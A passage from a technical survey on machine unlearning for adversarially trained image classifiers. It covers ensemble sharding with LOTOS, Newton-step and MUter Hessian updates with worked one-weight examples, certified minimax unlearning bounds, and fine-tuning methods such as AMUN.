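He supports this with an inequality. If both networks' losses change by at most $L$ times the change in the input, and the attack moves the input by at most $\epsilon$, then their average losses on the perturbed inputs differ by at most $2L\epsilon$ plus their difference on clean inputs. Smoother networks have a smaller $L$, so they must behave more alike under attack. This doesn't prove that transfer rises, since both losses could be low. He calls the link a conjecture, and the evidence for it comes from the experiment.

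His remedy is *LOTOS*, a training method he developed earlier with two colleagues (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2024). LOTOS takes the input direction that a layer in one network stretches most, and adds a penalty to the training loss if the corresponding layer in another network stretches that direction beyond a set length. A perturbation that strongly affects one network should then have less effect on the others. For convolutional layers, the usual kind in image networks, penalising one direction per layer was enough.

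Their test of ensemble size on CIFAR-10 gave these robust accuracies:

| Training of the members | One network | Three members | Nine members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.1% | 16.4% | 17.0% |
| Smoothed | 26.2% | 26.4% | 27.5% |
| Smoothed, with LOTOS | – | 32.2% | 45.1% |

Without LOTOS, a plain vote gains only about one point from eight additional networks. With LOTOS, going from three members to nine adds 13 points. The benefit is less certain in another of their comparisons, where three members reached 36.3% with LOTOS and 35.2% with smoothing alone, a gap about as large as the reported variation between runs.

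All these figures come from perturbations computed on separately trained networks. An attacker with the ensemble's own weights would probably do better. The ensemble members in these experiments all learned from the same images, and those in the table had no adversarial training. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues report that LOTOS also helps adversarially trained ensembles, but they too tested against perturbations from other networks.

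LOTOS also conflicts with SISA. Its penalty compares every pair of models during training, so the images in shard 3 influence the weights of shard 7's model. Deleting one image exactly would mean retraining all ten models. The owner could train the models in a fixed order and penalise each one only for resembling earlier ones. A deletion from shard 3 would then require retraining models 3 to 10, and a random deletion would affect 5.5 models on average instead of one. Assigning each model its own directions before training, without using any data, might require less retraining because it would keep the shards isolated. Nobody seems to have tried either approach.

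No published study seems to have measured the overall robust accuracy of a sharded, adversarially trained model. Zhao and colleagues report only how often attacks succeed on chosen targets after chosen deletions. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) lists accuracy, training time and retraining time as its outcomes. The missing experiment is feasible, since training ten shard models takes about as much compute as training one full network. Running PGD on their averaged probabilities would show how much robustness the vote recovers. Until someone does this, full retraining in batches is the safer choice wherever the owner has the resources for it.

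## Updating the weights with second derivatives

When retraining would take too much computation, a model's owner can estimate the weights that retraining would produce and update the model to them in one step. The gradient of the loss on the forget set gives the direction of the update, and the loss's second derivatives determine how far to move the weights. For adversarially trained models, the main method of this kind is MUter, which extends an older one-step update for ordinary models.

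### The Newton step for an ordinary model

When training has converged, the gradients of the individual losses $L_i$ cancel out at the original weights $\theta^*$:

$$\sum_{i\in S}\nabla L_i(\theta^*)=0.$$

The retrained weights $\theta^r$ meet the same condition on the retained set alone. If they lie close to $\theta^*$, a first-order expansion of the gradient connects the two:

$$0=\sum_{i\in S_r}\nabla L_i(\theta^r)\approx\sum_{i\in S_r}\nabla L_i(\theta^*)+H_r(\theta^r-\theta^*).$$

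$H_r$ is the Hessian of the retained set, the matrix of second derivatives of its total loss. As in the first-order update, the retained set's gradients at $\theta^*$ sum to minus those of the forget set. Solving for $\theta^r$ gives the Newton step:

$$\theta^u=\theta^*+H_r^{-1}\sum_{i\in S_u}\nabla L_i(\theta^*).$$

This is the first-order update with $H_r^{-1}$ in place of the step size $\tau$, so the weights move less in directions where the loss curves sharply and more where it is nearly flat.

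Suppose a model has one weight $w$ and fits it to the numbers 0, 2 and 10 by minimizing the summed loss $\tfrac12(w-a)^2$. The trained weight is their mean, 4. To delete the 10, the owner divides its gradient, $4-10=-6$, by the Hessian of the loss on the two remaining points, $1+1=2$. Adding the result, $-3$, to the weight gives 1, the mean of 0 and 2. This matches retraining exactly because the loss is quadratic.

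Influence-function updates often use the Hessian of the whole training set, which the owner can compute before any request arrives. In the example, that Hessian is 3, so the weight moves by only $-2$ and ends at 2. The error is large because the request removes a third of the data. If it removed one example in a thousand, the Hessians with and without that example would be almost the same.

For smooth, strongly convex losses, the Newton step's error is at most of order $(m/n)^2$ when $m$ of $n$ training examples are deleted, compared with a bound of order $m/n$ for leaving the model unchanged. If 1% of the data is deleted, these bounds are 0.0001 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

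Deep networks don't have such a loss. Theirs may be flat in some directions and curve downwards in others, so the Hessian may have no usable inverse, a problem that *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (2024) describes for trained networks. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) adds a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, replacing $H_r^{-1}$ with $(H_r+\lambda I)^{-1}$. In a direction with curvature 0.0001 and gradient 0.01, the undamped step is 100, and $\lambda=0.1$ cuts it to about 0.1. If $\lambda$ is much larger than all the curvatures, the method reduces to the first-order update with $\tau=1/\lambda$, so $\lambda$ has to be tuned just as $\tau$ did.

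Even with a usable inverse, the prediction can be poor. *IMU* (2025) cites a large empirical study in which influence functions often failed to predict the effect of retraining deep networks. Their accuracy depended on depth, width and regularisation. These findings concern ordinary networks, and adversarial training adds another difficulty.

### When the perturbations move too

Since the worst perturbation $\delta_i(\theta)$ depends on the weights, changing the weights affects the gradient both directly and through the perturbation. The direct Hessian, $\partial_{\theta\theta}L$, holds the perturbation fixed, so it accounts for only the direct effect.

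Liu and colleagues derive the missing part. At a maximum strictly inside the budget, the loss has zero slope in $\delta$, and this must remain true as the weights move. Differentiating that condition with respect to the weights gives

$$\partial_{\delta\theta}L+\partial_{\delta\delta}L\,\frac{d\delta_i}{d\theta}=0,
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
\frac{d\delta_i}{d\theta}=-(\partial_{\delta\delta}L)^{-1}\partial_{\delta\theta}L.$$

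The full rate of change of the gradient is the total Hessian,

$$D_i=\partial_{\theta\theta}L-\partial_{\theta\delta}L\,(\partial_{\delta\delta}L)^{-1}\,\partial_{\delta\theta}L,$$

in which the subtracted product is the indirect Hessian. MUter puts $D_i$ into the Newton step and evaluates everything at the perturbed inputs:

$$\theta^u=\theta^*+\Big(\sum_{i\in S_r}D_i\Big)^{-1}\sum_{i\in S_u}\nabla_\theta L(\theta^*,x_i+\delta_i).$$

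The one-weight model shows the effect if it gains an adversary. Let the loss be

$$\tfrac12(w-a)^2+w\delta-\tfrac12\delta^2,$$

maximised over $\delta$, with the same data 0, 2 and 10. The worst perturbation is $\delta=w$, which leaves $\tfrac12(w-a)^2+\tfrac12w^2$ to minimise. Over the three points the derivative is $6w-12$, so the trained weight is 2. Without the 10 it is $4w-2$, so retraining gives 0.5.

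At $w=2$ and $\delta=2$, the gradient of the deleted point is $(2-10)+2=-6$. The direct Hessian is 1 per point, or 2 for the two retained points. The total Hessian is $1-1\cdot(-1)^{-1}\cdot1=2$ per point, or 4 for the two retained points. MUter's step is therefore $-6/4=-1.5$, which moves the weight to 0.5, the same value that retraining gives. With the direct Hessian, the step is $-6/2=-3$, which is twice as large as it should be and moves the weight to $-1$.

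This overshoot is typical of an interior maximum, where the loss curves downwards in $\delta$. Subtracting the indirect Hessian therefore adds upward curvature in the weights and shortens the step.

### Three stages and a linear system

MUter organises the work so that most of it happens before anyone asks for a deletion.

1. Before any request, the owner computes the total Hessian of every training example, adds them up and stores the sum with the original weights.
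2. When a request arrives, the owner recomputes the worst perturbation of the example in question, along with its gradient and second derivatives, and solves for the change in the weights.
3. Afterwards, the owner subtracts the example's total Hessian from the stored sum and adds its gradient to a running total of the deleted gradients.

In the example, the stored sum starts at 6. Deleting the 10 lowers it to 4 and brings the gradient total to $-6$. If the 2 is deleted next, its gradient at the original weight is $0+2=2$. The gradient total becomes $-4$ and the stored sum 2, which gives a step of $-4/2=-2$. MUter takes this step from the original weight of 2, not from the 0.5 left by the first deletion, so the result is 0, the same as retraining on the one remaining point.

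Always starting from the original weights prevents errors from accumulating across requests, but the expansion has to approximate a larger change in the weights as deletions add up. The owner must also keep weights that were trained on the deleted data, and after a single deletion the stored gradient total is that one person's gradient. Anyone who obtained these files could learn something about the data the owner claims to have removed.

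Computing a large inverse takes a lot of time and can be numerically unstable. For the requested example, MUter avoids it by solving a larger linear system with an auxiliary unknown $\alpha$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}M-\partial_{\theta\theta}L & \partial_{\theta\delta}L\\ \partial_{\delta\theta}L & -\partial_{\delta\delta}L\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\Delta\theta\\ \alpha\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}g\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

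$M$ is the stored sum before the deletion, $g$ is the gradient total including the new request, and the derivatives are those of the deleted example. In the one-weight model, the two equations are $5\,\Delta w+\alpha=-6$ and $\Delta w+\alpha=0$, which give $\Delta w=-1.5$, as before. For a large model, the owner can solve the system with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that uses the matrix only to multiply vectors.

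The stored sum still contains an inverse for every training example. Liu and colleagues approximate it with the first terms of a Neumann series, the matrix version of a geometric series:

$$(\partial_{\delta\delta}L)^{-1}\approx\sum_{j=0}^{k}\big(I-\partial_{\delta\delta}L\big)^j.$$

They stop at $k=100$ for their neural networks and at $k=3$ for their models of handwritten digits.

### Perturbations at the edge of the budget

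The derivation assumes that the worst perturbation lies strictly inside the budget, but in standard adversarial training it usually lies on the edge, at least for most pixels. The objection that follows is a new, unpublished derivation.

Suppose the one-weight model has the limit $|\delta|\le0.5$ instead of the penalty $-\tfrac12\delta^2$. The loss is then $\tfrac12(w-a)^2+w\delta$, and for any positive weight the worst perturbation is 0.5. The derivative over all three points is $3w-12+1.5$, so the trained weight is 3.5. After the 10 is deleted, the derivative is $2w-2+1$, so retraining gives a weight of 0.5.

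The worst perturbation is 0.5 both before and after the deletion, so the direct Hessian omits nothing. The deleted point's gradient is $3.5-10+0.5=-6$, the step is $-6/2=-3$, and the weight reaches exactly 0.5. The indirect Hessian is undefined because the loss is linear in $\delta$, which makes $\partial_{\delta\delta}L$ zero.

| Method | Weight with a penalty on $\delta$ | Weight with a limit on $\delta$ |
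|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2 | 3.5 |
| Retraining | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total Hessian | 0.5 | undefined |
| Direct Hessian, perturbed inputs | −1 | 0.5 |
| Direct Hessian, clean inputs | −2 | 0.25 |

MUter's linear system does have a solution in this case, but that solution deletes nothing. Because $\partial_{\delta\delta}L=0$, the second equation reduces to $\Delta w=0$, so the weight stays at 3.5.

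The direct step isn't always exact at the edge either. If the data are 0, 0.8 and 10, the trained weight is 3.1 and retraining without the 10 gives 0. The direct step overshoots slightly, to $-0.1$, because the worst perturbation would jump from 0.5 to $-0.5$ as the weight crossed zero. The indirect Hessian doesn't correct this because it accounts only for smooth changes in the perturbation.

Logistic regression under a per-pixel budget behaves the same way. The worst perturbation depends only on the signs of the weights, so it stays the same until a weight changes sign. Until then, the direct Hessian at the perturbed inputs is the exact second derivative of the adversarial loss.

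The same problem affects most image networks. A Wide ResNet is built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network's outputs are linear in the input, and the usual classification loss is a convex function of those outputs. The loss therefore never curves downwards in $\delta$, which a strict smooth maximum inside the budget would require. With ten classes, it curves in at most nine of the 3,072 directions in a CIFAR-10 image, so $\partial_{\delta\delta}L$ has no inverse.

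Liu and colleagues don't answer this objection. Their proof applies the implicit function theorem to every perturbation without requiring the maximum to lie inside the budget, and it doesn't treat maxima on the edge separately. The 2025 survey *How Secure is Forgetting?* repeats their explanation that older methods fail because they miss the indirect Hessian.

The Neumann series is also a problem because it converges only if every eigenvalue of $\partial_{\delta\delta}L$ lies strictly between 0 and 2. At an interior maximum no eigenvalue is positive, so the series as printed cannot converge where the formula is valid. In the first example, $\partial_{\delta\delta}L$ and its inverse are both $-1$, but the series gives $1+2+4+8=15$ at $k=3$. A stored sum computed from that value would move the weight up from 2 to about 2.14 instead of down to 0.5.

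Reversing a sign repairs the interior case. For a small enough constant $c$, the series

$$-c\sum_{j=0}^{k}\big(I+c\,\partial_{\delta\delta}L\big)^j$$

converges to the inverse whenever all the eigenvalues are negative. With $c=1$, its first term already gives the right answer in the example.

In a ReLU network, no choice of sign is enough, because each direction without curvature contributes $k+1$ to the printed series, or 101 for $k=100$ and 201 for $k=200$. The stored sum, and therefore the deletion, can depend on how many terms the owner computes.

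A better formula would treat pixels at the edge as fixed. If $F$ is the set of pixels strictly inside the budget, then

$$D_i=\partial_{\theta\theta}L-\partial_{\theta F}L\,(\partial_{FF}L)^{-1}\,\partial_{F\theta}L,$$

provided that the loss curves downwards in those pixels and that the others stay at the edge. If $F$ is empty, only the direct Hessian remains. An owner can easily count how many pixels are in $F$. With a budget of 8, a step size of 2 and ten PGD steps, a pixel whose gradient keeps its sign reaches the edge within eight steps even if it starts at the opposite one.

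The correction is different for other kinds of budget. If the budget limits the perturbation's overall length, the worst perturbation stays on the surface of a sphere but turns smoothly as the weights change. The direct Hessian leaves out the effect of this turning, and the correction for it depends on the curvature of both the sphere and the loss.

### Distance to the retrained model

MUter performed better in the experiments than this analysis suggests. Liu and colleagues measured the distance between each unlearned model's weights and those of the retrained model. The distance grew with the number of deletions for every method, but MUter stayed closest throughout. It also came closest to the retrained model in robust accuracy. Both results held for the linear models and for the last layer of the Wide ResNet.

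The linear results are harder to explain. One of the six competing methods was a Newton step with the direct Hessian at perturbed inputs. This step should be almost exact for logistic regression, but it ended up further from the retrained weights than MUter did.

Weights that cross zero may be part of the reason. The digit experiments used a budget of 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and adversarial training with such a large budget tends to leave many weights near zero. A Newton step can push these weights across zero, while retraining would hold them in place. But MUter's correction doesn't model such crossings any better. The original models may also not have fully converged, or the code may differ from the printed formulas. The indirect Hessian does not convincingly explain MUter's lead in a linear model.

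A small experiment could settle this. One would train logistic regression on the digits until the gradient is practically zero, compute the worst perturbations exactly, and delete 1% of the data separately with the direct Hessian, MUter as printed, and the edge-aware formula. The model has fewer than 800 weights, so the inverses are easy to compute exactly.

Distance between weights is a sensible measure in these experiments because the problems are close to convex. Even for the Wide ResNet, the adversarial loss is convex in the last layer's weights, since it is the maximum of many convex functions, one for each possible perturbation. Retraining that layer therefore gives roughly the same weights each time. The measure would be of little use for a deep network trained from scratch, which can reach very different weights on each run and still behave much the same.

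Freezing the other layers also keeps the Hessian small. The Wide ResNet has about 36.5 million weights, and their full Hessian would need about 5.3 petabytes at four bytes per entry. The last layer has 6,410 weights, and its Hessian needs 164 megabytes. MUter as published stores the whole matrix, so it cannot run on all the layers of such a network.

### How much time it saves

MUter processes a single deletion request far faster than retraining. The last column of the table gives the number of single deletions that take as long as one retraining, calculated as the retraining time divided by the time per deletion.

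| Model and dataset | 1 deletion | 10 deletions | Retraining | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 0.009 s | 0.106 s | 62 s | 5,800 (49% of the data) |
| Logistic regression, forest data | 0.007 s | 0.071 s | 194 s | 27,000 (5%) |
| Wide ResNet, Lacuna-10 faces | 4.18 s | 41.69 s | 932 s | 220 (5%) |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.81 s | 37.57 s | 5,260 s | 1,400 (3%) |

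The largest forget set tested on CIFAR-10 has 4,000 images. Deleting them one at a time at this rate would take 4.2 hours, nearly three times as long as retraining the last layer. Liu and colleagues also derive a batch version, which solves one linear system for the whole batch but still needs the second derivatives of every deleted image.

When adversarial training is faster, retraining becomes quicker than unlearning after far fewer deletions. With single-step FGSM instead of PGD, retraining on CIFAR-10 took 790 seconds and ten deletions took 36.84 seconds. At that rate, retraining is quicker from about 210 deletions, or 0.4% of the data.

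The response times also leave out the first stage, in which the owner computes a total Hessian for every training image before the first request. If each image took one second, this stage would take 14 hours for CIFAR-10, more than nine times the retraining time. The preparation is worthwhile only if many requests arrive separately and each needs a quick answer. An owner who has a month to respond and can collect requests into a batch gains little from MUter when only the last layer needs retraining.

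A second-order method is easier to justify for the whole network, because full adversarial retraining takes much longer. The method would have to avoid storing the Hessian, but it could compute Hessian-vector products instead, each of which takes about as long as two gradient computations. Computing the worst perturbations once with seven PGD steps, then running 20 rounds of conjugate gradients over the retained data, would take the equivalent of about 50 gradient passes, compared with 800 for 100 epochs of seven-step adversarial training. The direct Hessian at perturbed inputs would be a reasonable place to start, with damping for the flat directions. Nobody seems to have tested this on an adversarially trained network, and the poor record of influence functions in deep networks is a reason for caution.

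### Later second-order methods

Recent work has improved second-order deletion mostly for ordinary models. In *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replace the stored Hessian with one vector for each training example. They compute each vector by tracking the gap between the weights in the actual training run and those in a hypothetical run without the example. A training step on other examples multiplies the gap by $I-\eta H$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $H$ is the Hessian of the current batch. A step that includes the example also adds that example's share of the gradient. To delete the example, the owner adds its vector to the trained weights, which takes milliseconds.

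This method doesn't require a convex loss or a fully converged model, but it does require a lot of storage and preparation time. Storing the vectors of 50,000 images for all the layers of the Wide ResNet would take about 7.3 terabytes, which is far less than the full Hessian would need but still large for a small dataset. The preparation time grows with the square of the number of examples.

The recursion should carry over to adversarial training if most perturbations lie at the edge. The owner would use the direct Hessians at the perturbed inputs of each step. Qiao and colleagues did not try this. The vectors could become inaccurate if the worst perturbations jump during a long training run.

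*Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) saves time by reusing one example's precomputed update for similar examples. Its formula is guaranteed to remain stable if the example's gradient is shorter than $\sqrt\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the damping. For a typical damping of 0.01, this limit is 0.1. Well-trained ordinary models usually meet this condition. In a robust model, many perturbed training images may still have a high loss and therefore a long gradient, so the condition would need checking for each request.

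In *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026) study sequences of deletions in which, unlike in MUter, each deletion starts from the result of the previous one. They consider regularised generalised linear models with about as many weights as examples, and the deletions may add up to a fixed share of the data. The owner adds noise to each model before publishing it.

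The number of Newton steps needed for each deletion depends on which weights the owner may keep and what the guarantee covers. If the owner may keep the weights from before noise was added, one step is enough to certify each published model separately, and two are enough to certify the whole sequence. If the owner may keep only the published models, the next update starts from noisy weights, and the numbers rise to two and three, respectively. This stricter requirement seems closer to what someone who requests deletion would expect. MUter doesn't meet it because it needs the original weights for every later request.

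Second derivatives can also help predict which deletions will damage a model. Liu and colleagues use the total Hessian to define an influence function that measures how much one example contributes to an adversarially trained model. This function has the same difficulty at the edge of the budget. *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* (2025) estimates how removing a training example would change a linear model's loss on perturbed test inputs, so an owner could rank deletion requests by expected effect before carrying them out. But the method pushes each test input just across the decision boundary, however far away that is, so the estimate doesn't describe an attack with a fixed budget.

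### Certified unlearning for min-max problems

MUter can add Gaussian noise to the new weights, but Liu and colleagues only tested different amounts and did not derive how much a deletion guarantee requires. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 moves the last layer's 6,410 weights a distance of about 0.8, so an owner would want to add as little as possible.

Liu, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Minimax Unlearning with Generalization Rates and Deletion Capacity*, calculate the amount. They study problems of the form

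$$\min_\theta\max_\nu\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(\theta,\nu;z_i),$$

where $z_i$ is a training example and $\nu$ is the adversary's variable. Their method updates both variables with total Hessians and adds noise to both. A faster version uses the total Hessian of the full training set, so it needs no new second derivatives when a request arrives. In the one-weight model with a penalty, this version would move the weight by $-6/6=-1$, to 1 instead of 0.5, because a third of the data is too much to ignore.

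For the fast version, they prove that each updated variable lies within $Cm^2/n^2$ of its retrained value, with

$$C=\frac{8\sqrt2\,G^2\ell^3\rho}{\mu^6}+\frac{2\sqrt2\,G\ell^2}{\mu^3}.$$

$G$, $\ell$ and $\rho$ limit how fast the loss, its gradient and its second derivatives can change. $\mu$ is a lower limit on the curvature, upwards in $\theta$ and downwards in $\nu$. Noise with the standard deviation

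$$\sigma=\frac{2Cm^2}{\gamma n^2}\sqrt{2\ln(2.5/\zeta)}$$

then gives the deletion guarantee with parameters $\gamma$ and $\zeta$. Ten times as many deletions require a hundred times as much noise.

The constants can make the guarantee worthless in practice. For 500 deletions from 50,000 examples, with $\gamma=1$, $\zeta=10^{-5}$ and all four constants equal to 1, the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of 0.014, which is harmless. Reducing only the curvature $\mu$ to 0.1 raises the standard deviation to about 11,000.

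Liu, Lou and colleagues define deletion capacity as the largest number of deletions that keeps the primal-dual risk, a measure of expected loss on new data, below a fixed level such as 0.01. In $d$ dimensions, the noise has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt d$, which here grows as $\sqrt d\,m^2/n^2$. Keeping that length below a constant allows the number of deletions, $m$, to be of order $n/d^{1/4}$.

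The alternative is to train with differential privacy from the start, which masks the effect of every possible deletion in advance, so the owner never has to change the model. The known bound for this baseline grows as $dm^2/n^2$ and gives a capacity of only $n/d^{1/2}$. The min-max method's capacity is therefore larger by a factor of $d^{1/4}$, which is about 9 for the last layer of the Wide ResNet and 78 for all its weights. Only this ratio is meaningful, because the missing constants depend on the loss, as does whether any deletions are possible. For ordinary convex losses, *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023) also proves an upper limit on what methods like this baseline can achieve.

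Even the best certified method can hardly be more accurate than retraining. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, prove this for ordinary training. Up to constants and the ratio of the loss's largest to its smallest curvature, the lowest possible excess loss on new data is

$$\frac1n+\Big(\frac mn\Big)^2e^{-2\gamma/(d+2)},$$

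and retraining achieves it without the exponential factor. With $\gamma=1$ and 6,410 weights, that factor is 0.9997. Newton deletion adds a further term, $d^2m^4/(\gamma^2n^4)$, for its noise. Ignoring constants, this term overtakes the ordinary sampling error $1/n$ after about 40 deletions from 50,000 examples. So a certified Newton step saves computing time, but the owner may have to accept a less accurate model in return.

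The min-max certificate doesn't extend to a deep adversarially trained network. Liu, Lou and colleagues prove their main results for losses that are strongly convex in the weights and strongly concave in the adversary's variable. They add a regularisation term to cover losses that are only convex and concave, and leave the general case to future work. A deep network's loss is not convex in the weights and, with ReLU units, not concave in the perturbation.

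The adversary's variable doesn't match adversarial training either. In their problem, all the examples share one $\nu$, which amounts to using the same perturbation on every image. Adversarial training has a separate $\delta_i$ for each image. Stacking these into one vector gives about 154 million entries for CIFAR-10, and each example's loss would depend on only 3,072 of them. The loss would be flat in all the others, which breaks the assumption that each example's loss is strongly concave.

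Even where the assumptions hold, the certificate covers forgetting and not robustness. The definition compares the noisy unlearned model with a retrained model that has the same noise added. The guarantee in the first section was stronger in this respect because it compared the unlearned model with one retrained without added noise. Enough noise makes any two models hard to tell apart, as Shang and colleagues point out, and it can ruin both. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) therefore adds a separate requirement that the result stay close to the minimum of the loss on the retained data.

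The bound on the primal-dual risk limits the average damage, but it applies to loss and doesn't show what share of images the model still classifies correctly under PGD or AutoAttack. An owner who adds noise to get a certificate should attack the noisy model that people will use and compare its robust accuracy with that of a model retrained without noise.

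## Fine-tuning the model to forget

Fine-tuning continues the original model's training for a few epochs with a changed objective. It needs only the gradients that training already computes, so it works on every layer of a deep network. It doesn't guarantee forgetting, so the owner has to tune the settings and then test whether the data is gone.

### Three objectives

Many fine-tuning methods add a term for the forget set to the usual loss on the retained set:

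$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{|S_r|}\sum_{i\in S_r}L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\frac{\kappa}{|S_u|}\sum_{i\in S_u}F(\theta,x_i,y_i).$$

In continued training, $F$ is zero. The network is no longer trained on the deleted images, and its fit to them weakens as the weights drift. The learning rate must be high enough to cause this drift, but the drift also disturbs the fit to the retained images.

In gradient ascent, $F=-L$, so fine-tuning raises the loss on the deleted images. The usual classification loss is minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability, so it can rise without limit. With the weight Hatami and colleagues used, $\kappa=0.1$, cutting the correct label's probability on the deleted images from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-8}$ changes no prediction but lowers the objective by 0.92. This would offset a rise in the retained loss from 0 to 0.92, which corresponds to a probability of about 40% for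 a retained image's correct label.

With random labels, $F$ is the loss for a randomly chosen wrong label. This loss can't fall below zero, which makes training more stable. But a retrained network would still classify most deleted images correctly, as it does test images, so training on wrong labels can push accuracy on the deleted images below what retraining would give.

*AMUN* compares all three on ordinarily trained ResNet-18 networks after deleting a random 10% of CIFAR-10. The last column gives a membership inference attack's AUROC for distinguishing deleted images from test images, where 50% is random guessing. An unchanged model would score about 64%.

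| Method | Accuracy, deleted images | Accuracy, retained images | Accuracy, test images | Attack AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 94.5% | 100.0% | 94.3% | 50.0% |
| Continued training | 95.2% | 96.6% | 92.2% | 52.1% |
| Random labels | 95.5% | 97.5% | 92.2% | 51.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 98.9% | 99.2% | 93.4% | 61.0% |
| AMUN | 95.5% | 99.6% | 93.5% | 50.2% |

Even after a search over learning rates, gradient ascent tended to destroy the model or leave it nearly unchanged. A version without access to the retained set reduced test accuracy to 5.1%, which is worse than guessing. But when the forget set was half the training data, a model trained with the same version still classified every deleted image correctly.

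### Adversarial loss on the retained set

Fine-tuning a robust model on clean images moves its weights away from the minimum of the adversarial loss. The obvious precaution is to generate new adversarial perturbations of the retained images for every batch, as in the original training. The deletion studies discussed here don't compare fine-tuning on clean and perturbed images in a robust network, so we have to infer the likely effects from the two training objectives.

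The choice between clean and adversarial loss affects continued training most. With clean loss, the network forgets partly because the objective differs from the one it was trained on, and it loses robustness for the same reason. With adversarial loss, the objective is almost the same as the one already minimised, so the gradients are small and the weights move slowly. The owner may have to raise the learning rate or train for longer to make the network forget as much, and longer training risks robust overfitting.

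In gradient ascent, an adversarial retained term resists any step that makes retained images easier to attack. The term for the forget set needs more care. If it also uses perturbed images, the objective contains

$$\min_\theta\Big(-\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big),$$

which is the same as maximising the loss over both the weights and the perturbation. The attack and the fine-tuning then work together instead of against each other. The network can lower this objective by becoming very wrong at a single perturbed point near each deleted image, even if it still recognises the clean image perfectly. One small step of this kind is the first-order update, which approximates retraining. Many steps could simply create weak spots.

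Random labels cause a similar problem when the deleted images are perturbed, because the network has to learn the wrong label everywhere within the perturbation budget rather than only at the clean image. This changes far more of the decision boundary. For both methods, it therefore seems safer to use adversarial loss for the retained images and clean loss for the deleted ones.

The extra computation is manageable. If the original training ran for 200 epochs and took the time that Shafahi and colleagues list for seven-step PGD, ten adversarial epochs on 90% of the images would take about four hours, compared with 35 minutes for ten clean epochs. Full adversarial retraining would take about 20 times as long as the adversarial fine-tuning.

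### How AMUN works

AMUN, short for Adversarial Machine UNlearning, uses adversarial examples to forget. It aims to make the network less confident about the deleted images, because a retrained network is typically less confident about images it has never seen. For a deleted photograph of a cat, the procedure is as follows:

1. The owner runs fifty-step PGD within a small distance of the photograph. The distance is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, not the largest change to a pixel.
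2. If the network still predicts "cat", the owner doubles the distance and runs the attack again until the prediction changes, for instance to "dog".
3. The owner stores the perturbed photograph with the wrong label, "dog".
4. After doing this for every deleted image, the owner fine-tunes the network on the retained images, the deleted images with their correct labels, and the stored examples with their wrong labels.

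If the retained set is unavailable, the owner fine-tunes the model on only the deleted images and their adversarial examples. For very large forget sets, using the adversarial examples alone worked somewhat better.

The network already predicts "dog" at the stored point, so training on that label contradicts little of what it has learned. But the original photograph is very close and still labeled "cat". To fit both, the network has to place its boundary between them, and its confidence in "cat" falls. The change should stay local because the two points are much closer together than two training photographs usually are.

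The choice of point and label affects test accuracy. *AMUN* describes controls that attach the wrong label to the unaltered photograph, give the adversarial example a different wrong label, or replace the adversarial example with a random point at the same distance. All three reduced test accuracy more than AMUN's own method, especially without the retained set.

Someone who asked for erasure may be surprised that the procedure trains on their photograph again. The model's owner has to keep the photograph until the fine-tuning ends. Because the distance doubles at each attempt, the stored example can be almost twice as far away as the nearest one.

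### What the theory promises

*AMUN* also gives a bound for deleting one image $x$ with label $y$. Let $x'$ be its adversarial example, at distance $d$ and with wrong label $y'$. After one gradient step,

$$\|\theta^u-\theta^r\|^2\le\|\theta^*-\theta^r\|^2+\frac{2}{\beta}(Kd-C),$$

$$C=L(\theta^*,x',y)+L(\theta^u,x',y')-L(\theta^r,x,y)-L(\theta^r,x',y').$$

As before, $\theta^*$, $\theta^u$ and $\theta^r$ are the original, unlearned and retrained weights. $K$ limits how fast the loss can change with the input, and $\beta$ limits how fast its gradient can change with the weights. If $C$ exceeds $Kd$, the step brings the model closer to the retrained one.

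This rarely has to happen for a robust model. The original loss at $x$ is close to zero by assumption, so the loss at $x'$ can be at most $Kd$, and the first term of $C$ can at most cancel $Kd$. The bound then guarantees an improvement only if the unlearned model has a higher loss for the wrong label at $x'$ than the retrained model. Suppose the retrained model is robust enough to assign 90% probability to the correct label at $x'$. Its loss for the wrong label is then at least 2.3. The original model's loss for that label is at most 2.3, because the label is its top choice among ten, and fine-tuning normally lowers that loss further.

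The theorem's assumptions don't fit robust models either. Besides a convex loss, the theorem requires near-zero loss on the training data, but the retrained TRADES network in the same paper classifies only 94.2% of its training images correctly. AMUN might still work well on robust models, but the evidence has to come from experiments.

### Does AMUN undo adversarial training?

Adversarial training teaches a model to predict the correct label at perturbed points near each training image, while AMUN teaches it to predict a wrong label at such a point. AMUN also conflicts with the second term of the TRADES loss, which penalizes differences between the model's outputs on clean and perturbed images.

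The conflict is direct only when the stored example lies within the budget used for training. If the network resists every perturbation within 8/255 of an image, AMUN has to search beyond that limit, where adversarial training did not constrain the network's prediction for that image. AMUN also measures a perturbation by its Euclidean length, while the training budget limits the change to each value. A perturbation of length 1.74 can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 and stay within the budget, but a much shorter one can exceed the budget by changing a few values a lot.

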